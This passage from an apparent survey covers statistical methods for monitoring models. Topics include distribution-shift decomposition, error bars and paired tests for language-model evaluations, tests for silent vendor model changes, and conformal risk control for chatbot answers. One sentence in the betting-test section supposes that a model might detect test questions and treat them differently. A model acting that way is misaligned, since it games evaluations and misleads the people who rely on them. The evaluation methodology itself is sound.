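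Some procedures test possible causes in a fixed order without making clear that the order is a choice. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which deals with credit scores, first tests whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the fall in performance, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to the model. Errors in the first two estimates are therefore also attributed to the model.

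Cai and colleagues reply that other definitions of the shared distribution led to much the same qualitative conclusions in their experiments. A better reply is that the order should depend on the decision the company faces. The company cannot choose its users' languages, so it needs to know how much it would gain *now* by restoring the old miss rates. Restoring them would lower the rate from 9% to 7%, the 2-point gain in the first row. The other rows apply to different questions. The company's decision does not determine which graph or input description to use, so the company still has to test any repair on new labelled cases.

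Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, avoids the question of order by measuring only how much the relation between inputs and labels has changed. One classifier separates old cases from new using the inputs alone, and a second uses the labels as well. If the second does better, the relation has changed. The method doesn't measure how much the change harms the model's performance, so it cannot replace a decomposition of the risk.

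### Which patients and which features

An average can hide a group for which the model has failed. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) first split the fall in performance into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. They then estimate how well a shift in each individual feature explains the variation in that fall across kinds of patients. The estimates come with confidence intervals that are accurate in large samples. The method builds on the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of 1973, which economists use to divide income gaps between groups in a similar way.

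A model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital was 70% accurate on patients in general but 53% accurate on those with heart failure, mainly because their inputs differed. A simple comparison of averages showed a significant difference in nearly every feature, while the new method singled out two diagnoses, one of them related to drug use. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

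*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead of estimates. The user chooses the size of the smallest group to protect and the largest loss of performance to tolerate. The method searches half of the data for a group whose loss exceeds that limit, then tests the group on the other half so that the search does not inflate the false alarm rate. It does this separately for changed inputs and for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. If either test finds a harmed group, a second stage looks for features whose shift could explain the harm.

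In the second stage, the null hypothesis is that a feature *does* explain the harm, and the method keeps every feature for which it fails to reject that hypothesis. With a 5% test and enough data, it wrongly discards a correct explanation at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a feature it keeps is 95% certain to be a cause. A small hospital may have too little data to reject anything, and would then be left with a long list of possible causes.

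The method was useful for another readmission model, whose accuracy fell 6 points when it was moved from one hospital to another. Accuracy fell 15 points in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. The main suspected cause of both kinds of shift was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the test for changed inputs no longer found a significantly harmed group.

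A single fault had therefore appeared both as a change in the inputs and as a change in their relation to the outcome. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) explains why this happens when hospitals change what they record or when they record it. Even if the patients are the same, both change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical case, in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there produces different data for the same patient.

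### Which causes are common

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the three-term decomposition to tables of census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of old and new populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In at least 80% of the pairs, the main cause was a changed relation between the features and the outcome, which they suspect is due to missing features. For example, a model of incomes trained in California lost about 10 points in Puerto Rico. Adding how well people spoke English as a feature cut the loss to about 2 points, but the same feature did not help in South Dakota.

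The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the work to eight datasets and 172 pairs of distributions. Across these pairs, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes is still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed to be robust to shifts do no better than ordinary ones.

These findings may not apply to a monitor, which usually follows one place over time, because nearly all of the pairs compare different places. In Liu and colleagues' example of a change over time, in New York from 2010 to 2017, the changed relation explained only 13% of the fall in performance. But EuroSCORE's failure over time was a concept shift, so changes over time don't follow a simple rule either.

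The relation between inputs and labels seems to change less for images than for tables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which tests 7,650 shifts between places, explains that people label images consistently, whereas tables often lack variables that affect the label. Zhang and colleagues likewise attributed most of the performance loss on tumour images from different hospitals to changed inputs. The screen reads text, which people also label consistently until users invent a code or the company redefines harm.

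The newest evidence is mixed and weaker. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies four of eight business tasks as mainly covariate shift and the other four as both covariate and concept shift. It bases this on changes in inputs, label frequencies and accuracy, none of which directly measures the relation between inputs and labels. Accuracy also rose in six of the eight tasks. In *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026), a controlled experiment, changing the label frequencies lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average, while adding strong noise to the inputs lowered it by about 20. The experiment shows how much each change can lower accuracy, but not how often each occurs.

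### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult but familiar inputs are more frequent | Reweight the old cases, then retrain or reset the threshold | Few, to check the result |
| Label frequencies changed | Correct the probabilities for the new frequencies | Few, to check the result |
| All probabilities are off by a similar factor | Recalibrate | Some |
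| The relation changed in one group | Add a missing feature, or collect labels there and retrain | Many, from that group |
| Inputs are new | Collect labels and retrain; withdraw the model for those inputs until then | Many, of the new kind |
| Someone records the data differently | Correct the data | Few, to check the result |

Targeted repairs can require less new data than general ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on the income model with 250 new labels. Accuracy improved more when the labels came from the group where the relation between the inputs and income had changed most than when they were chosen at random.

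General retraining can also do harm. Singh and colleagues studied a health insurance model transferred from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUC from 0.69 to 0.73 but left one group with an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing. An update aimed at the failing group and the suspect features reached 0.75 overall and 0.66 in the group that general retraining had harmed. The intervals for 0.73 and 0.75 overlap, so the targeted update's overall advantage is uncertain.

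In the two-language example, undoing the changed relation would not be enough, because the miss rate would still be 7%, above the 5% limit. The screen was always weak in Spanish, and the company now has more Spanish users. With the English miss rate at 3%, the company has to reduce the Spanish miss rate from 18% to 8% to meet the limit. It can do so immediately by lowering the threshold for Spanish alone, and then collect Spanish labels to train a better screen. If the lower threshold blocks so much that the chatbot becomes useless in Spanish, the company should withdraw the chatbot in that language until the new screen is ready.

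## 2023 to 2026: Error bars for language models and tests for silent changes

The company can retrain its own screen, but it rents the language model that writes the chatbot's answers. The vendor may change that model overnight and keep the same name, so every few months the company tests it on the same 500 questions with known answers. The model gets 91% of them right in March and 88% in June. The drop could be a real decline or chance.

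Published scores of language models have mostly come without the information needed to tell whether one model's lead over another is more than noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes that developers usually print the highest score in bold and don't necessarily test whether the difference could be noise.

### Standard errors and clusters

Miller treats the questions as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. If $s_i$ is the score on question $i$ and $\bar s$ the average over $n$ questions, the standard error, which measures how far the average typically strays from its true value, is

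$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}}.$$

The second form applies to answers scored as right or wrong. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed, so $\bar s\pm1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ is a 95% confidence interval. It runs from 88.5% to 93.5% for March and from 85.2% to 90.8% for June. The standard error of the difference is 1.9 points (the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors), so the interval for the fall runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points. Because this interval includes zero, the company can't rule out luck.

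Many tests break the assumption of independence. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get most of them wrong together. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, which adds up the products of deviations within each cluster $c$ of related questions:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s).$$

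On the reading test DROP, the correction raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

### Asking the same question several times

A language model draws its answers partly at random, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Let $x$ be the model's chance of answering a question correctly, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its score over repeated attempts at that question. With $K$ answers to each question,

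$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac1n\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

Suppose the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Then $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $E[\sigma^2]$ is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variance. The analyst has to average the answers to each question before calculating the confidence interval. Treating 500 questions with four answers each as 2,000 independent results would make the interval too narrow.

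Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, as a way to reduce noise without repeating questions. At temperature zero, a model always gives its most likely answer, so it gets each true-or-false question either always right or always wrong. In the example, the variance between questions triples to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single random answer at the normal temperature, so the company gains no precision, and repeating questions no longer helps. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

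### How pairing saves questions

The company would like a test with an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 91% to 88%, and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it puts different questions to the two versions, the number each version needs is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.91\times0.09+0.88\times0.12)}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}630.$$

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 500 questions per version, the chance of detecting the fall is only about one in three.

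Asking both versions the same questions is much more efficient, because hard questions lower both scores and cancel out of the difference. Let $b$ be the share of questions only the March version gets right, and $c$ the share only the June version gets right. The score falls by $b-c$, and the variance of the difference on one question is $b+c-(b-c)^2$, which replaces the second bracket in the formula.

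| Right only in March | Right only in June | Correlation of the scores | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9% | 7.9% | 0 | 1,630 |
| 6% | 3% | 0.53 | 780 |
| 4% | 1% | 0.74 | 430 |

The score falls by 3 points in every row. The company can use the lower rows only if it kept the March answers for each question, and many published reports give just the total.

Miller gives a similar calculation for scores between 0 and 1 and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. The correct figure is about 730, because the stated correlation of 0.5 gives a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 used in the formula. The advice that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions is still sensible, since the scores of many pairs of models have a correlation below 0.5, and comparing them takes more questions.

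### Twenty right out of twenty

Good questions are expensive, so many tests for the strongest models are far smaller. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, list a mathematics contest with 15 problems and a set of 75 machine learning competitions. They accept that scores need error bars but object to computing them with the central limit theorem (CLT) when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

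They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. The simple 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. The shortfall at 100 questions is modest, but the formula fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. If it gets 20 out of 20 right, for example, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width.

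Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps every candidate accuracy under which the observed score $\hat p$ would be unsurprising, and uses the candidate's standard error instead of the observed one. With $z=1.96$ it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. After $k$ right answers out of $n$, the distribution over possible accuracies is $\mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\,1+n-k)$, and the interval is its middle 95%. The table also includes the exact binomial interval from the 1930s.

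| Interval | 20 right of 20 | 19 right of 20 | 910 right of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 100% to 100% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 89.2% to 92.8% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 89.1% to 92.6% |
| Bayesian | 83.9% to 99.9% | 76.2% to 98.8% | 89.1% to 92.6% |
| Exact binomial | 83.2% to 100% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 89.1% to 92.7% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval to the exact one, which they consider too wide. Their preference is reasonable for comparing models, but their figures are averages over all possible accuracies. For a model whose true accuracy is 99.2%, Wilson's interval on 20 questions contains that accuracy only if the model answers every question correctly, which happens 85% of the time. The Bayesian interval has the same weakness. A company that must certify a limit should use the exact interval.

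Small tests are even harder to analyse when their questions are clustered. In the simulations, Miller's clustered formula also gave coverage that was too low when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters reached the right coverage, but it had an advantage because the researchers generated the data from the model it assumes.

Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the simple formula is safe, and the number of questions is indeed the wrong thing to count. If a model gets 0.5% of answers wrong, a test of 1,000 questions contains about five mistakes, and the simple interval covers the truth only about 87% of the time. The formula suffices when a test has hundreds of independent questions and the model gets at least several dozen right and several dozen wrong. March's 500 questions, with 45 mistakes, are just about enough. (No interval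 corrects for questions that leaked into the model's training data, a problem that Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, lists among the main difficulties of testing.)

### These questions or all questions like them

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the choice of test questions adds uncertainty only to the estimate of generalized accuracy.

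For 198 questions whose chances of success are spread evenly, Miller's variance formula gives these standard errors:

| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |

Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test itself but not on questions in general. The company can use benchmark accuracy alone to find out whether its vendor has changed the model, because any fixed list of questions will do. To estimate how often its users get wrong answers, it needs generalized accuracy and questions like the ones they ask.

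Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, if $p_{ij}$ is the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly,

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_i+r_j,\qquad r_j\sim N(0,\sigma_r^2).$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the model's ability and $r_j$ is the question's easiness. A model with $\beta = 2.2$ has a 90% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, 55% for one with $r=-2$ and 98.5% for one with $r=2$. All the models share the same question effects, so every model's answers help estimate how hard each question is. In *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, topepo had already called Miller's approach correct but short-sighted, because statisticians have had generalized linear models for half a century and these models handle nearly every variant of the problem.

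NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). For generalized accuracy, the mixed model gave estimates close to the plain averages, with narrower intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the usual standard error was too large because it includes variation from the choice of questions.

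The statistical model also showed patterns that average accuracy does not. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. The models tended to get the same penguin questions right or wrong every time, but their answers to a single fallacy question varied more. A developer can look for a common flaw in the penguin questions, but asking again and taking a majority vote is more promising for the fallacies.

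The narrower intervals depend on the added assumptions, such as normally distributed difficulties. Even with a mixed model, finding no evidence of a difference between two language models does not show that they are equally good. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses a mixed model, with an effect for each language model, question and paper, to compare language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. It reports no evidence of a difference between four of them and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Showing that the four are as good as Gemini would take a test whose null hypothesis is that they are worse.

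### Agents that fail differently each time

For agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, variation between attempts can matter more than the average. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its guide to automated tests. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024, while an overall index of reliability had barely improved.

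Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe the study in full and extend it to 15 models. They ran each task five times and measured consistency as the average of $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$, where $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task has the same accuracy but scores 0.04. (Five runs flatter an erratic agent a little. One that succeeds by the toss of a coin scores 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.)

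Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Most agents coped well with failing tools but did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Stated confidence had come closer to actual success rates, but on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, it had not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the index is a matter of choice. It gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety so that averaging cannot obscure rare disasters. Some of the evidence is also thin. The second benchmark, a simulated customer service desk, had only 26 tasks left after the researchers removed those with errors, and an accuracy of 80% on 26 tasks has a standard error of 8 points. Newer models have since overtaken the latest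 ones in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Even if the ranking is out of date, the measurement is worth copying, because the company cannot learn from one run per task whether an agent's failures will recur.

### GPT-4 in March and June

Concern about hosted models that change over time grew in 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

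The fall was too large to be sampling error, but *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* exposed a different fault in the test. All 500 numbers were prime. When the critics added 500 numbers that were not, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was doing the arithmetic. The critics also objected to the programming test, which counted code as a failure if the model put any extra text around it. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the original paper had not shown a loss of capability.

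Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two sides' results differ largely because they chose different composites. The critics used products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About four in five of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which makes them easy to recognise as composite, and the March version could apparently handle these easy cases.

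The revision also shows that GPT-4 had stopped following the instruction to write out its reasoning. Its responses averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June. A change in behaviour, like a loss of capability, is a problem for a company whose software relies on the instruction, but if only the behaviour has changed, a new prompt may restore the old performance.

Chen and colleagues also measured mismatch, the share of questions to which the two versions gave different final answers. On a puzzle about counting certain numbers, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed. Mismatch needs no answer key, so the company could calculate it on real traffic. But it needs a baseline, because a model with randomness in its output will sometimes give different answers to the same question even when the model hasn't changed.

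### Which model is the vendor serving?

OpenAI had offered the March and June versions under separate dates, but other changes come without notice. A vendor may quantize a model, storing its numbers with fewer digits to save money, or add a hidden statistical watermark to its text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) looks for such changes with a two-sample test, which compares the hosted model's answers with those from a trusted reference.

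Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, the similarity-based measure described earlier. It compares only answers to the same prompt, and the similarity of two answers $y$ and $y'$ is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word):

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf 1\{y_i=y'_i\}.$$

"The cat sat down" and "The cat lay down" have the same word in three of four positions. Comparing answers by position is crude, since one extra word at the start of either sentence would leave no matches. Checking whether whole answers are identical is cruder still, because long answers almost never are, so a small sample would contain no matches to count.

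In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false alarm rate. It also detected models after a little further training, even when that training was on computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much worse at detecting a mild rounding of the model's numbers from 32 to 16 bits.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models at nine companies, using Meta's published models as the reference. Eleven failed. With a false alarm rate of about 1% for each, chance would explain less than one failure. Each audit cost under a dollar. One company's version of a Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. (Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose versions all passed. The paper discloses this and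 states that no company saw the results before publication.)

A failed audit shows that a model differs from the reference, but the difference may be harmless. The measured distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on programming tasks. If a model's maker keeps it private, there is no published reference, so a company using the model has to save a large sample of answers while it is satisfied with the model and compare later answers with that sample.

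### Faults that the maker's own tests missed

A model can also get worse without anyone intending to change it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another put odd characters into answers or broke the code in them. A third, in the step that picks the next token, sometimes led to worse choices. In its worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

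Users complained about a decline in Claude's performance before Anthropic understood the cause. At first their reports looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic ran benchmarks and tried new releases on small groups of users first, but these tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited how much engineers could see of the failed conversations.

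Another possible reason is that a fault affecting few requests barely lowers overall accuracy, so by the power formula it takes many more questions to detect. Suppose a fault lowers accuracy from 91% to 72% on the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 3 points, and detecting the drop takes the 1,630 questions per version calculated above. If it affects 1%, overall accuracy falls by 0.19 points, and detecting the drop takes about 360,000 questions per version. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's notice that one fault had affected a small percentage of requests since 5 August and became more frequent only on 29 August.

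Counting the symptom directly takes far less data. If stray foreign characters normally appear in 1 in 100,000 English answers and a fault raises that to 1 in 1,000, two such answers among 3,000 would be strong evidence of the fault. This works only for symptoms that someone has thought to count, and it would not have revealed a model that simply chose worse words.

For the general case, the company can combine pairing with the betting tests described earlier. Weekly audits at a 1% false alarm rate would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, but with a betting test the company can check the gambler's wealth after every question. If the model has not changed and it answers a question correctly once and wrongly once, the correct answer is equally likely to be the old one or the new one. A gambler who starts with \$1 can therefore multiply the money by 4/3 whenever the old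 answer was right and the new one is wrong, and by 2/3 when the reverse is true. Without a change in the model, the chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most 5%. This holds even when questions are clustered, because the hypothesis concerns only the model's own randomness.

If 6% of the answers change from right to wrong and 3% change from wrong to right, the alarm comes after about 590 questions on average. Each comparison needs an old answer that has not been used before, because reusing one would count the same chance result again. The company should therefore save dozens of answers to every question while the old version is still available. The test will miss a change that corrects as many answers as it spoils, and it assumes that neither the vendor's system nor the model itself detects the test questions and treats them differently.

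## 2023 to 2026: Risk control for generated answers and agents

A test score such as 88% describes a model's answers in general, but a user relies on one answer at a time. Suppose the company wants to promise that at most 5% of its chatbot's factual answers are wrong. For the model that sorts blocked answers, conformal prediction could check every type of harm and list the plausible ones, but it can't check every possible text a chatbot might write. Since 2023, researchers have instead put thresholds on other decisions, such as when to stop writing drafts, which claims to delete, or whether to answer at all.

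### Drafts until one is probably right

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, let a model write drafts until the collection probably contains an acceptable one. The procedure has three thresholds:

1. Draw a draft from the model.
2. Discard it if the model gives it too low a probability, or if it overlaps too much with a draft already kept.
3. Stop when the kept drafts score high enough as a set, for example when the best of them is probable enough. Otherwise return to step 1, up to a limit of 20 drafts.

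The loss is 1 if none of the kept drafts is acceptable. To set the thresholds, the company tests many combinations on calibration questions with the Learn then Test method described earlier. The miss rate on new questions then stays within the limit with 95% confidence, provided the questions are independent draws from one distribution.

Sometimes no combination passes, and the method returns no setting. Suppose a model's drafts are acceptable 60% of the time on half of the questions and never on the other half. Even 2,000 drafts per question would fail on half of the questions, although the average chance of an acceptable draft is 30%. If the chance were 30% on every question, nine drafts would be enough for a 5% limit, because 0.7⁹ is about 4%.

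The user also has to work out which draft is the good one, because the guarantee doesn't identify it. A radiologist can do this with five reports, but someone who asks a chatbot for a fact usually can't.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return a single answer and make it less specific until it is probably true:

1. GPT-4 splits an answer into separate claims.
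2. It writes five more answers to the same question. A claim's score is the number of these in which the claim reappears.
3. For each calibration answer, a person labels every claim. The answer's safe cut-off is the lowest score at which all the claims left are true, and stay true at any higher cut-off.
4. With $n$ calibration answers and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the method takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th lowest safe cut-off. It deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below this, and GPT-4 merges the rest.

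Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 5, 3 and 1, and only the claim with a score of 3 is false. The safe cut-off is 4, which deletes the false claim but also the true claim with a score of 1.

The loss is 1 if the shortened answer still contains any false claim. If the questions are exchangeable, the probability of this is at most $\alpha$, averaged over questions and calibration sets. In a test on biographies, about 25% of GPT-4's original answers were entirely true. Raising that share to 80% required deleting about half of the claims. A gain of about 15 points required deleting a quarter of the claims on real Google search queries, and a similar gain on mathematics problems required deleting a tenth. Each test had only 50 hand-labelled answers, half for calibration and half for checking, so the share of entirely true answers varied between random splits with a standard deviation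 of about 9 points.

Deleting claims works better for a biography than for a proof, where later steps depend on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that Mohri and Hashimoto require only that the reference facts support each remaining claim separately. Their method can therefore delete a step and keep the conclusion that depends on it. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) add in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that using a language model to smooth over the gaps left by deletion may bring false claims back.

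An alternative to filtering is to choose among whole drafts. The method multiplies the scores of a draft's claims, keeps the drafts whose product passes a calibrated threshold, and picks one at random. The draw also includes a "no answer" option with a small fixed weight. With a weight of 1% and two of ten drafts above the threshold, the method declines to answer about 5% of the time, and if no draft passes, it always declines. In tests on biographies and mathematics, the answers were more useful than filtered ones under the same guarantee, but the method has to generate several complete drafts for every question.

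### Answering or passing the question on

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies risk control to models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. If a model's confidence is too low, the comparison goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the comparison gets no verdict, and a person can decide it.

The loss is 1 if a verdict differs from the view of most human annotators. For the score, they ask the judge the same question five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's past choices, and average the probabilities. This works better than the judge's own stated confidence, which was too high even for GPT-4. They then set the confidence threshold by fixed-sequence testing with an exact binomial bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set,

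$$P(\text{verdict agrees with people}\mid\text{a judge gives a verdict})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The cascade gave a verdict on 55.7% of summary comparisons with a target of 90% agreement and 500 calibration cases. It reached the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, just above the 90% that the guarantee requires. Picking GPT-4's threshold from the observed agreement, without allowing for chance, gave slightly more verdicts (57.7%) but reached the target in only 47.5% of splits. With an easier target of 80% agreement on chatbot conversations, the cascade decided 79.1% of cases, and the two cheaper judges handled most of them.

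### Errors per answer and errors per question

Jung and colleagues limit errors among the verdicts given. Mohri and Hashimoto limit them among all questions asked, and an answer that has lost every claim counts as true. Atabuzzaman and colleagues likewise assign zero loss to an empty image description. Suppose a filter empties 60 of 100 answers and leaves a false claim in 20 of the other 40. It meets an 80% guarantee, although half of the answers that users can read contain a falsehood. (Most of the biographies in Mohri and Hashimoto's test lost about half of their claims, not all of them.)

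Any chatbot can meet a limit on the share of all questions it answers wrongly by answering fewer of them. A chatbot that is wrong 80% of the time could answer one question in eight, chosen at random, and give wrong answers to only 10% of all questions. Users care about the share of the answers they receive that are wrong, and a limit on that share can be impossible to meet.

### When no useful threshold exists

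Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much a system must withhold to meet a limit per answer. Suppose a model gets 240 of 1,000 questions wrong and the limit is 10%. Even a perfect score, which withholds only wrong answers, can leave no more than 84 wrong ones among the 760 right ones, because 84/844 is just under 10%. The system must therefore withhold at least 156 answers. In general, for a base error rate $\mu$ above the limit $\alpha$,

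$$P(\text{withhold})\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If the loss never exceeds some $M$ below 1, $M$ replaces the 1. The algebra is elementary, as Kotte says, but it holds for every method and any amount of calibration data.

With a useless score, the error rate among the answers given is 24% at every threshold, so the system must withhold everything. Real scores lie between these extremes. Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. The table shows four of the datasets at a limit of 10%, with error rates and AUCs averaged over the models. The last column assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width.

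| Questions | Base error rate | Answerable with a perfect score | AUC of the best real score | Answerable with that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities exams | 33% | 74% | 0.67 | 3% |
| Trivia | 44% | 62% | 0.82 | 22% |
| Science exams | 52% | 54% | 0.60 | Almost none |
| Google queries | 80% | 22% | 0.81 | 0.4% |

How well a threshold works depends on both the base error rate and the quality of the score. The scores for trivia and Google queries are about equally good, but the model is wrong so often on Google queries that a threshold would have to be 37 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. The humanities exams have the lowest error rate of the four, but their score hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

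Proving that a threshold works takes further data. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence requires at least 22 answers above the threshold, even if all of them are correct. If only 3% of questions get an answer above the threshold, collecting 22 takes more than 700 labelled questions.

Kotte compared three bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, with limits of up to 20%. Hoeffding's bound certified 51, a bound that uses the observed variance certified 72, and a betting bound certified 80. None of the certified combinations exceeded its limit on the test data. In 72 of the 80, the losses varied little, for example when models extracted data into a fixed format with an error rate of only about 3%. At a limit of 40%, the best bound certified 13% of the combinations for question answering. Combining several scores into one certified nothing that a single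 score had not.

The guarantee was therefore easiest to get for the tasks where people need it least. The models are small by current standards, and stronger ones have lower base error rates, so more of these tasks may now be certifiable. A company can find out with little effort by measuring $\mu$ before trying to certify a task.

### Error budgets in a cascade

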